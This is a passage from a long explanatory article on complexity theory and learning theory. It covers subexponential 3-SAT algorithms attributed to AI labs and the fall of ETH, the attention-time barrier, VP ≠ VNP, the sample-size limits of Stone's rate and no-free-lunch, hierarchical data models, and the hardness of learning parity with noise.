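- If c is 0, the second clause scores (1 − T)b. Two of the settings that satisfy the first clause have b = 1, so these assignments contribute 2(1 − T).

The total is 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second clause becomes "c or c" and no longer mentions b, so the formula splits into a part with a and b, which has three solutions, and a part with c, which has one. The total there is therefore 3 × 1 = 3. A straight line with height 3 and slope −2 at T = 1 has height 5 at T = 0, which is the correct count.

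With many variables, no single value of T cuts every connection, so the algorithm lets a clause depend on other groups through a few summaries, such as the number of true variables in a group. It tries every combination of summary values, and for each combination the groups are independent again. As in the example, it also needs slopes and higher rates of change, because the polynomial's degree is higher than the number of values of T at which the formula splits. These take a lot of computation, since the formula stops splitting as soon as T changes.

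Making the groups smaller requires more summaries, and reducing the number of summaries requires more rates of change. Most of the proof is about keeping the group size, the number of summaries and the number of rates of change low at once. It uses about √log n/(log log n)² groups, so a group has on the order of n(log log n)²/√log n variables, and searching a group exhaustively takes 2 to that power steps. The fraction of variables the algorithm searches exhaustively shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is enough to refute ETH. An appendix in OpenAI's paper uses a different method to reach the slightly better bound given above.

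Anthropic's algorithm rewrites the count as one large sum over K tables, where each pair of tables shares a string of bits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how the algorithm substitutes a signed sum of simpler terms for the requirement that shared strings agree, merges groups of tables, and repeats. Each level of this recursion squares K, which doubles log K, and multiplies the exponent of the running time by about 1/√2. The exponent therefore falls only in proportion to 1/√log K.

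### The input sizes where it would help

The saving grows extremely slowly. The table shows the value of log log n/√log n, with logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1. It also shows the base b for which the running time is bⁿ.

| n | log log n/√log n | Base b |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 2.07 |
| 10⁶ | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.66 | 1.58 |
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 0.39 | 1.31 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.13 | 1.10 |

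At a thousand variables, the formula is worse than exhaustive search. It matches the best earlier 3-SAT method only at about 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, and the real constant is much larger than 1. Dias and Lima, who use natural logarithms, calculate that the bound would beat exhaustive search only above about 10¹²⁶ variables with a constant of 3, and only above about 10³⁵¹⁷ with a constant of 10.

Szeider's threshold of 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses applies to the algorithm in the appendix. The method that uses the number T is an exhaustive search for formulas with up to about 2^(10¹⁰) variables. Dias and Lima examined when the proof guarantees a gain. When the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables, they found no guarantee until the formula has more than 2^(10⁹) variables and clauses in total, which is too many for any computer to store.

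Majdoddin compared Anthropic's algorithm with the best earlier methods. For counting solutions when there are as many clauses as variables, tighter analysis and several improvements lowered the crossover, the size at which the algorithm becomes faster, from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰. For general 3-SAT, the crossover is still around 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables. He also estimates that no algorithm using the same kind of grid recursion can gain anything for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so better constants won't close the gap.

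None of this rules out a practical subexponential algorithm of some other kind. Dias and Lima prove that the simplest version of OpenAI's method needs at least 2^(c√n) steps on random formulas, for some constant c > 0, but this bound is far below the best running time anyone has achieved, and it does not apply to other versions of the method. At realistic sizes, 3-SAT is about where it was before October 2026, in that every known method takes exponential time in the worst case and no one has proved that this is necessary.

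### What the refutation changes

Results that assumed ETH or SETH have lost that support, although many of their conclusions may still be true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a slightly weaker assumption, Stearns and Hunt's 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), can replace ETH in much of the literature. SH is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict SH, because they divide the exponent n by roughly √log n, which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. The table shows what happens to three of the old barriers.

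| Problem | Exponents ETH ruled out | Exponents SH rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring a network of n vertices with three colours | anything growing more slowly than n | n^(1−ε) |
| Finding a round trip through all n vertices of a network drawn without crossings | anything growing more slowly than √n | n^(1/2−ε) |
| Finding k mutually linked vertices, one from each row of a k × k grid | anything growing more slowly than k log k | k^(1−ε) |

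The first two barriers hardly change. The third loses its logarithmic factor, which SH is too coarse to detect.

Some conclusions that relied on ETH are now false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT also yield subexponential algorithms for Vertex Cover and Independent Set (finding vertices with no edges between them). The task in Cluster Editing is to turn a network into separate groups, each fully connected inside, by adding or removing at most k edges. Cao and Chen conjectured that this problem has an algorithm subexponential in k, and others refuted the conjecture assuming ETH. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows how to turn any algorithm for 3-SAT into one for Cluster Editing, which makes the conjecture true.

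Many NP-complete problems get no speedup from the new algorithms. A tour of n cities takes about n log n bits to write down, so a straightforward translation of the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT needs at least that many variables. Substituting n log n for n in the new bound gives an exponent of roughly n√log n · log log n, which is worse than the exponent of n in the Held–Karp method. Computational Complexity notes that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^(o(1))) steps, where the power of n tends to zero. The new algorithms are far slower than that, and they neither settle P versus NP nor improve practical SAT solvers.

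Separate work that month produced a faster algorithm for Subset Sum, the problem of finding some of n given numbers that add up to a target. The classic method splits the numbers into two halves, lists the total of every subset of each half, sorts the two lists, and looks for a pair of totals, one from each list, that adds up to the target. This takes about 2^(n/2) steps. The *OpenAI Math Collection* of 7 October includes an algorithm that takes O(2^(0.49n)) steps. For 100 numbers, this is twice as fast, ignoring constants. When the numbers are large, every known method still takes exponential time.

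### The barrier for transformer attention

Machine learning also had a barrier based on SETH. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, rely on an operation called attention, which compares every token (a word or part of a word) with every other. With n tokens this takes about n² comparisons, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Alman and Song asked in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023) whether a program could approximate the result very accurately without making all these comparisons.

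Each token enters the calculation as lists of numbers, whose length they took to be proportional to log n. They showed that if all the numbers stay well below √log n, a method exists that takes only slightly more than n steps. If the numbers can be as large as a certain multiple of √log n, SETH implies that no method takes n^(2−ε) steps for any ε > 0. Attention weights each pair of tokens by the exponential of a measure of how well the two match. When the numbers are large, good matches dominate the result, so an accurate answer would reveal whether any exist. Finding such pairs is closely related to the orthogonal vectors problem.

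SETH is false, so this argument no longer shows that attention needs quadratic time. Its refutation doesn't imply that a faster method exists, because the reduction only turns k-SAT into attention. One could keep the barrier by assuming directly that the orthogonal vectors problem takes nearly quadratic time. Part of the old support also survives because, as Brunner and colleagues note, nobody has refuted the version of SETH for formulas with clauses of any length. The two-list argument above works for those formulas too, but it needs more positions per string than Alman and Song's setting allows.

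Even before SETH was refuted, this barrier was modest. It was quadratic, not exponential, and applied to worst-case inputs and very accurate answers. Engineers could avoid it by accepting a rougher approximation or designing a network that doesn't compare all pairs.

### A barrier with a proof, and some without

Valiant's conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI both proved in November 2026, is about the permanent of an n × n grid of numbers. The permanent is the sum of all n! products formed by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, it is ad + bc. The determinant, here ad − bc, differs only in that half of the products are subtracted, and it can be computed in polynomial time. Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications.

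Aaronson reports that Anthropic's proof shows the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0, and that OpenAI's proof gives a power of 5/4 instead of 4/3. Anthropic's bound equals n^(c(log n)^(1/3)). With c = 1 and natural logarithms, this is only about n^2.4 for n = 1,000,000, whereas the best known methods take about 2ⁿ operations. The theorem therefore proves only a small part of the barrier that people believe exists. But it doesn't depend on an unproved hypothesis, so no later discovery can undermine it the way the refutation of ETH undermined many other results.

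A day later OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which settles how far anyone can improve on methods like Strassen's. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by the lower bound than by the value, because he had not expected the bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. He also predicted that AI would find algorithms that break cryptographic systems now in use.

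On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. Most practical cryptography relies on problems with no known fast solution, though nobody has proved that none exists.

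### How much to trust an unproved barrier

Theorists argued about this well before ETH fell. In 2016 Moshe Vardi published an editor's letter in Communications of the ACM, *The Moral Hazard of Complexity-Theoretic Assumptions*. Fortnow replied the same year on the Computational Complexity blog with *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*. He took Vardi to be objecting mainly to press coverage that oversold such results, such as reports that nobody could improve on the standard method for edit distance. Fortnow conceded that some of the assumptions, including SETH and the Unique Games Conjecture, were too strong for anyone to be completely confident in them. But he thought that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon, and that they therefore indicated extreme hardness.

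Ten years later, AI has disproved SETH and proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Of the consequences Fortnow gave as examples, the limit on approximating Vertex Cover is now a theorem, and the quadratic barrier for edit distance has lost its main support. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a respected hardness conjecture can turn out true or false.

Experts had not trusted all these conjectures equally. The MIT notes of 2020 mention a hypothesis stronger than SETH, under which the known savings for k-SAT are the best possible up to a constant factor, and suggest that the complexity theorist Ryan Williams would give it at most a 10% chance of being true.

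ETH claimed that no 3-SAT algorithm could reduce the exponent of the running time by even a slowly growing factor. Decades of failure to find a usable 3-SAT algorithm were poor evidence against an algorithm that only helps on formulas too large to write down. Those failures are better evidence that large worst-case formulas cannot be solved in practice, but they were mostly failures by human researchers, and AI systems have now found algorithms that those researchers missed.

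Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP changed much less than one might expect. The refutation of ETH lowered his odds in its favor from about 32:1 to 19:1, and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP raised them to 24:1. Such a small change seems reasonable, since his main reason for believing P ≠ NP never depended on ETH. Two days after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

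Brunner and colleagues are more guarded about SH, their own replacement for ETH. Their paper's "Line of Succession" section lists weaker hypotheses to fall back on if SH fails too.

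## Why learning in many dimensions can need exponentially many examples

Some learning problems need exponentially many examples, however much computing time is available. Unlike ETH, this barrier has been proven, so no new algorithm can remove it. But it applies only to learners that assume very little about the function being learned. With stronger assumptions, a modest number of examples can be enough.

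### Counting cells

Suppose each input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, which is a point in a d-dimensional cube, and a learner has to predict some quantity at every point. We can divide the cube into cells of side ε, with 1/ε cells along each edge and (1/ε)^d in total. With ε = 0.1, a square has 100 cells, a ten-dimensional cube has 10 billion, and a 100-dimensional cube has 10¹⁰⁰.

Now assume only that the quantity changes gradually, so that its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between them. It could be zero everywhere, or it could be zero outside one cell and equal the distance to the nearest wall inside that cell, reaching ε/2 at the centre. If no example lies in that cell, the data are all zeros in both cases, so any prediction for the centre is wrong by at least ε/4 in one of them. To guarantee an error below ε/4 everywhere, the learner needs an example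 in every cell.

Both functions fit the data perfectly, so more computation cannot show which is the true one. Letting the learner choose where to measure does not help either because, as with the lock with n switches, every attempt gives the same result until one hits the right place.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) expresses the same problem in terms of the distance between neighbouring examples. With n examples in d dimensions, this distance shrinks only as n^(−1/d). In 100 dimensions, halving it therefore takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many examples.

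### Stone's rate

Real data are noisy, and most learners aim for a small error on average, not at every point. In 1982 Charles Stone worked out how fast the error can fall in this setting. The best achievable mean squared error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2s/(2s+d))

where n is the number of examples, d is the number of input variables and s is the smoothness of the function. Roughly, s = 1 means that the function's values change gradually, s = 2 means that its slopes do too, and higher values extend this to further derivatives.

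Wu and Maggioni (2026), in *The Manifold-Index Model*, derive the rate in a few lines. A learner can predict the value at a point from the examples within some small distance b of it. Two errors result:

- The function varies within the neighbourhood, which adds a squared error of about b^(2s).
- The neighbourhood contains about n·b^d examples, so after averaging, the noise still adds about 1/(n·b^d).

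A wider neighbourhood reduces the noise but blurs the function. The best compromise makes the two errors equal, which happens at b = n^(−1/(2s+d)). Substituting this into either expression gives Stone's rate. Stone also proved the harder half of the theorem, that no other method can achieve a faster rate on all functions of smoothness s.

The table shows how many examples the formula requires for a mean squared error of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1.

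| Input variables (d) | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10⁴ |
| 10 | 10¹² | 10⁷ | 10⁴ |
| 100 | 10¹⁰² | 10⁵² | 10⁴ |

These figures are calculated with the theorem's constants set to 1. The true constants can depend heavily on d, so the table shows how the requirement grows, not exact sample sizes. *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) points out that the rate does not approach zero if d grows as fast as log n, and the natural logarithm of a trillion is only about 28.

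A method can beat Stone's rate only by assuming more about the function, as *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025) notes.

### No free lunch

The need for assumptions is even clearer if we also drop smoothness and allow every possible table of answers for n yes/no inputs. Exactly half of the tables that agree with the examples have "yes" in any given unseen row. Every learner is therefore right half the time on unseen rows, averaged over all possible tables. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996.

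The theorem's average gives every table equal weight, and nearly all tables look like random noise. Fewer than one in a million can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the table, because there are too few short programs. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about come from this highly structured minority. A learner that prefers simple answers can succeed on such problems, even though people sometimes cite the theorem as a limit on machine learning in general.

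A learner's inductive bias is its preference for some functions over others that fit the same data. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that every successful learner needs one, but it gives no reason to think that a good one is unavailable. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the theorem that deep learning must rely on features shared by all the datasets on which it succeeds. Theorists have proposed several candidates.

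### Smoothness and few variables

The last column of the table shows the effect of greater smoothness. If s grows in proportion to d, the exponential growth disappears from the rate. With 100 variables, though, this means about 50 well-behaved derivatives, which Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, considers implausible in practice. Some functions are not smooth at all. For example, adding the one word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning.

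The answer may also depend on only a few of the variables. If it depends on 2 of 100 variables and the learner knows which, the requirement at s = 1 falls from 10¹⁰² examples to 10⁴. If the answer instead depends on m weighted sums of the inputs, m can replace d in Stone's rate. Wu and Maggioni note that with a single weighted sum, a learner can under suitable conditions estimate the weights with an error that shrinks as 1/√n, so finding the right combination need not take many examples.

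A related assumption is that the function is a sum of functions of one variable each. Stone showed in 1985 that this assumption gives the one-variable rate, n^(−2s/(2s+1)). But the assumption rules out interactions, such as two drugs that are dangerous only when taken together. Images violate both assumptions, since whether a photograph contains a dog doesn't depend on just a few pixels or a few weighted sums of pixels.

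### Data near a low-dimensional surface

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, but choosing those numbers at random almost never produces an image that looks like a photograph. If photographs differ in only a few ways, such as pose and lighting, they lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. The number of dimensions of this surface is called the intrinsic dimension of the data. For a smooth function on such a surface, the intrinsic dimension replaces d in Stone's rate.

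Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this number for popular image collections from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours on a two-dimensional surface and about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions. The estimates for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, ranged from 7 to 13, depending on how many neighbours the calculation used. For ImageNet, a much more varied collection of photographs, they ranged from 26 to 43.

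To check the method, the team used a network that generates images from 128 numbers. They fixed all but ten of these numbers, so the images could vary in at most ten ways, and the estimates were about ten. They then trained a classifier to tell two breeds of dog apart in generated images. When they raised the count of unfixed numbers from 16 to 128, the classifier needed more examples to reach a given error. Resizing the images, from 16 × 16 up to 256 × 256 pixels, made little difference. The resizing test is fairly weak, because they enlarged images only by repeating pixels.

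Low intrinsic dimension reduces the number of examples needed, but not enough to explain why networks learn well from ImageNet, which has about 10⁷ images. With s = 1, Stone's formula still gives between 10²⁸ and 10⁴⁵ examples for data of 26 to 43 dimensions at the error level used in the table.

The assumption can also be wrong or impossible to check. Guarantees for data on a surface usually depend on its curvature and its reach, which is how far one can move away from the surface before the nearest point on it stops being unique. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, observe that researchers can rarely measure these quantities in realistic data. The assumption may also fail for language. Language models represent each token by a list of numbers, and *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) identifies tokens, including "Georgia", at which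 a statistical test rejects the idea that these lists lie on a smooth surface.

Wu and Maggioni propose a weaker assumption, that the data may fill the space around an m-dimensional surface but the answer depends only on the nearest point on the surface. Their method's mean squared error on such functions shrinks roughly as n^(−4/(m+4)), which is Stone's rate for s = 2 with m in place of d.

### Barron's class and symmetry

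In 1993 Andrew Barron identified a class of functions that neural networks can approximate without an exponential number of units. One can write most functions as a mixture of waves. Barron's condition is that C, the total size of the waves when each is multiplied by its frequency, is finite. A network with one hidden layer of N units can then achieve a mean squared error of at most a constant times C²/N, so the error falls as 1/N in any number of dimensions.

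However, C may itself grow exponentially with d. Wu and Maggioni note that such conditions can become harder to satisfy as the dimension increases. A standard argument shows that a function is in Barron's class if it depends on a single straight direction in the input space, but the argument fails when the direction is replaced by a curve. The theorem also guarantees only that a good network exists, not that training will find it.

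Symmetry makes some examples redundant. A dog is still a dog if it moves ten pixels to the left, so a learner with this symmetry built in does not need separate examples for each position. Favero cites a proof that, for a family of methods with fixed features, symmetry can divide the number of examples needed by the number of transformations that leave the answer unchanged. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 possible shifts, which would reduce 10¹⁰² examples to about 10⁹⁹. Larger symmetry groups help far more. Twenty interchangeable objects can appear in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and this number grows faster than exponentially with the number of objects. A learner with the wrong symmetry makes systematic mistakes, such as confusing 6 with 9 because it ignores rotation.

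### Functions built from small parts

Some functions of many variables are combinations of functions of few variables. For example, a function of four inputs could have the form g(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), where each part takes only two inputs. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber showed in 2020 that deep networks can exploit this structure. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a similar result, in which the error rate depends on the largest number of inputs to any one part. If every part of a 100-variable function takes two inputs, the rate is like that of a two-variable problem, even though all 100 variables affect the answer.

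*Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo, Poggio and colleagues, 2025) proves that every function a program can compute in polynomial time has this kind of structure. One can translate such a program into a logic circuit with a polynomial number of gates, each taking only a few inputs. The paper also shows that to approximate such a function to accuracy ε, a network with one hidden layer can need on the order of ε^(−d) parameters, while a deep network that copies the function's structure needs about d·ε^(−2). With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is 10¹⁰⁰ parameters against 10,000.

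Learning a function that a small circuit can compute doesn't require exponentially many examples, because there are relatively few small circuits. There are roughly G^(2G) circuits with G gates, and random examples quickly rule out those that are often wrong. After about G·log G examples, multiplied by a factor that depends on the accuracy required, the only circuits left are nearly always right. Finding one of them may still take an exponential amount of computation, which is a separate barrier.

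The theorem covers so many functions that it can't explain on its own why networks learn some tasks and fail at others. It even covers encryption, a polynomial-time computation designed to produce unlearnable output.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

To find out when networks can learn such structure, Cagnetta and colleagues built an artificial task called the Random Hierarchy Model. In one version there are eight classes, and the network has to name the class of a string of eight symbols. The strings are generated in three rounds:

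1. Each class has eight interchangeable pairs of high-level features that can stand for it, and the generator picks one pair.
2. Each feature in the pair also has eight interchangeable pairs of lower-level features, and the generator picks one for each. This gives four features.
3. The same step again turns the four features into the eight symbols that the network sees.

The researchers chose the lists of interchangeable pairs at random, making sure that no pair stands for two different things. An alphabet of eight symbols gives 8⁸ possible strings, or about 16.8 million. The classification isn't smooth, because changing one symbol can change the class. It doesn't depend on only a few variables, because every symbol can matter, and the data doesn't have low intrinsic dimension, because the strings fill the entire input space.

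The team trained networks on random samples of strings and recorded how many strings the networks needed before their error on new strings fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. For convolutional networks one layer deeper than the hierarchy, the number was close to (number of classes) × mᴸ, where m is the number of interchangeable pairs and L is the number of levels. In this version that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 strings, about 0.02% of the total. Each extra level doubles the length of the strings and multiplies the number of examples needed by eight, so the number needed grows as a power of the length. On a two-level version, networks with a single hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of strings, which grows exponentially with the length.

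The deep networks succeed by learning which pairs are interchangeable. Two pairs that stand for the same feature occur equally often with each class, while other pairs usually have different frequencies. In a small sample, random fluctuations hide these differences. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated that the differences become visible at about (number of classes) × mᴸ examples, which matches the experiments. Once a network treats interchangeable pairs alike, each pair acts as one symbol and the string is effectively half as long. Tests confirmed that the networks' internal layers respond almost identically to interchangeable pairs.

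The team then changed the rules so that every pair occurred equally often with every class. The hierarchy was still there, but in several of these tasks deep networks did little better than guessing even after training on more than 90% of all strings. Ordinary training therefore needs data that is not only composed of small parts but also contains statistical patterns in those parts that a learner can detect before it has learned the whole structure.

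As a rough check on real data, the researchers applied their formula to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With three levels and 5 to 15 interchangeable versions of each feature, the formula gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to the number modern networks need. This is weak evidence, because they had to guess the number of levels and versions.

### Which assumption explains deep learning

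Of these assumptions, composition now has the most support, partly because the others don't fully explain the success of deep networks. Favero points out that kernel methods, which compare inputs by a fixed measure of similarity, can already exploit smoothness and low intrinsic dimension, yet they often do much worse than deep networks on real tasks. Deep networks must therefore be using something more. Favero's thesis also reports that experiments on both images and text found an abrupt transition in the process by which diffusion models turn noise into data, as a hierarchical model of data had predicted.

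Language models allow a more quantitative test. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so a learner that treated every context as unrelated would soon run out of data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, and how much each additional token of context helps to predict the next. A larger training set makes weaker correlations detectable, so a model can use longer contexts. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that range, the two measurements determine how fast its error should fall as the training set grows.

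The predicted exponents were 0.185 for a collection of simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Transformers that the team trained from scratch improved at rates consistent with both, although nobody had fitted the theory to their error curves. The test covered contexts of only a few tens of tokens, far shorter than those of current commercial models. A hierarchical structure in language would explain the measured correlations, but the prediction does not assume one, so the result is better evidence that networks use regularities in text than that those regularities form a hierarchy.

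Theorists have also begun to prove that training can find hierarchical structure. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves this for a deep network that learns one layer at a time. The proof does not cover standard practice, in which engineers train all layers together. The claim that shallow networks cannot learn these tasks efficiently is still a conjecture. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026) cautions that even when a good network exists, there may be no method that can efficiently learn it from examples.

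Other evidence suggests that the structure of the data matters more than the details of the network. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which diffusion models of quite different designs produced nearly identical images from the same random noise. Researchers can predict much of such models' behaviour by assuming only that they rely mainly on local patches and adapt to geometric structure. Many researchers also believe that training favours simple functions, which would fit the answer to the no-free-lunch theorem. So far they have made this idea precise only in very specific settings, and Simon and colleagues list the right definition of "simple" as an open question.

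## Patterns that are easy to describe and hard to learn

A learner can have enough examples to determine a rule and still need an enormous amount of time to find it. The standard example is parity. Each input is a string of n bits, and its label is 1 if a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, but each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong ones, so slightly more than n examples usually leave only the right one.

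### Why a near miss looks like a bad guess

Suppose there are four bits and the hidden subset is {1, 3, 4}. The guess {1, 3} is wrong only about bit 4, so it predicts the label correctly whenever bit 4 is 0, which is 8 of the 16 possible inputs. The guess {2} is wrong about every bit and also predicts 8 labels correctly. For any number of bits, two different subsets give different labels on exactly half of all inputs, because they disagree only when the bits that belong to just one of them contain an odd number of ones. A learner that scores its guesses therefore gets no sign that it is getting closer, as with the lock with n switches.

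Michael Kearns's statistical query model makes this precise. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman) defines a statistical query as a request for the probability that a random labelled example has some property, such as "the first two bits are equal and the label is 1". The reply may be off by up to a tolerance τ. A learner with labelled examples can answer such a query itself by averaging over about 1/τ² of them. Many learning algorithms use data only through such averages, which also makes them robust to random errors in the labels.

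For parity, a statistical query gives a learner almost no information. If the labels are written as +1 and −1, each of the 2ⁿ parity functions is a vector with one entry per input. Any two of these vectors agree on half of their entries, so they are perpendicular. Each query also determines a vector, and the hidden subset affects the reply only through the overlap between its parity vector and the query's vector. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the query vector's overlaps with all the perpendicular directions add up to at most its squared length, which is at most 1/4 here. So no more than 1/(4τ²) subsets can shift the reply by more than τ. The same default reply is accurate enough for all the other subsets, so a learner that receives it can rule out only the few that would have shifted the reply further.

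With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, a query takes about a million examples and eliminates at most 250,000 of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, so eliminating all the wrong ones takes at least 5 × 10²⁴ queries. This barrier is a theorem with no unproved assumptions, but it applies only to methods that use statistical queries.

### When the barrier covers gradient descent

Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. That direction, the gradient, is an average of quantities computed from each example separately, so each of its components is a statistical query. For a typical hidden subset of 100 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is around 2⁻⁵⁰ of the gradient's normal size, far smaller than the random error in an average over any realistic number of examples. In experiments published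 by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah in 2017, an ordinary network no longer made progress on parity once the input reached a few dozen bits.

The barrier does not cover every form of gradient descent. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) showed that gradient descent on small batches of examples, with very precise arithmetic, can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm, because the updates carry information about individual examples. But the network has to be designed so that its gradient updates carry out the algorithm's steps.

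### Adding examples together

Without errors in the labels, parity is easy for a method that combines individual examples. Add two inputs bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, and the label of the result is the sum of their labels under the same rule. Take these four examples, again with {1, 3, 4} as the hidden subset:

| Example | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 |
| B | 0110 | 1 |
| C | 0011 | 0 |
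| D | 1011 | 1 |

The aim is to produce inputs with a single 1, because their labels show directly whether that bit is in the subset.

1. C + D is 1000, with label 0 + 1 = 1, so bit 1 is in the subset.
2. Adding 1000 to A gives 0100, with label 1 + 1 = 0, so bit 2 is not.
3. Adding 0100 to B gives 0010, with label 1 + 0 = 1, so bit 3 is in the subset.
4. Adding 0010 to C gives 0001, with label 0 + 1 = 1, so bit 4 is too.

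This is Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way to solve simultaneous equations. It takes on the order of md² steps for m examples of d bits, according to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026). For a thousand examples of a thousand bits each, that is about a billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

Elimination needs about n² bits of memory to store n examples of n bits, and Ran Raz proved that this is close to unavoidable. Any method whose memory grows more slowly than n² needs exponentially many examples, as *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems* (2026) summarises the result. A learner that reads examples one at a time and keeps only a short summary therefore faces an exponential barrier even when every label is correct.

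### A few wrong labels

Now suppose D's label is wrong and reads 0. Step 1 then excludes bit 1, which makes step 2 include bit 2, and steps 3 and 4 exclude bits 3 and 4. The result is {2}, which is wrong about all four bits and predicts new labels no better than a coin toss.

Longer sums are less likely to be correct. If each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ. Gaussian elimination on 100 bits typically adds about 50 examples to isolate one bit. With 10% of the labels wrong, such a sum is correct with probability 0.500007, and a reliable majority vote would require billions of independent sums. With 1,000 bits, it would require about 10⁹⁷ sums.

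For 100 bits, a few hundred examples are still enough to identify the right subset, because it agrees with about 90% of the labels and every wrong one agrees with about 50%. The difficulty is finding it without checking all 2ⁿ subsets. Theorists call this problem learning parity with noise (LPN).

One simple approach is to pick n examples at random, hope that all their labels are correct, run the elimination, and test the result on other examples. For 100 bits and 10% noise, this takes about 38,000 attempts on average, which is easy for a computer. For 1,000 bits at the same noise rate, it takes about 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts.

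Blum and colleagues found a method that grows more slowly, because it isolates each bit with a much shorter sum. For 100 bits, it could work like this:

1. Divide the bits into five blocks of 20 and collect about five million examples.
2. Group the examples that agree on the whole last block. In each group, add one example to all the others and discard it. The last block of every remaining input is now all zeros.
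3. Do the same for the next three blocks. Each remaining input is now a sum of 16 original examples, and only its first block can contain ones.
4. Look for the input 1000…0. There are only about a million possible first blocks and about as many remaining inputs, so it appears with a probability of roughly 63%.
5. Repeat with new examples and take a majority vote on the label. With 10% noise, each sum is correct with probability 0.514, so tens of thousands of votes settle the first bit. The other bits work the same way.

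Larger blocks allow shorter sums but require exponentially more examples to find matches. With blocks of about 2n/log n bits, the method takes 2^(O(n/log n)) examples and time. This is an improvement only when n is large enough, and at 100 bits and 10% noise the simple approach takes much less computation.

Lyubashevsky showed in 2005 that n^(1+γ) random examples are enough, for any small constant γ > 0, if the algorithm adds random groups of them together to create artificial ones. This raises the time to 2^(O(n/log log n)). *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) reports that both bounds are still the best known after more than 20 years. The paper's algorithm matches them on the related task of proving, when the labels are random, that no subset fits them much better than chance.

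The problem seems to stay hard even with much less noise. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy $k$-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), researchers widely conjecture that it is hard when only about one label in √n is wrong. For n = 10,000 bits, that is 1% of the labels, and the simple approach needs more than 10⁴³ attempts. Cryptographers build encryption on this conjecture, but no one has proved it. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls it a central open question whether the average-case hardness of LPN can rest on a worst-case assumption.

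### Small subsets and uneven inputs

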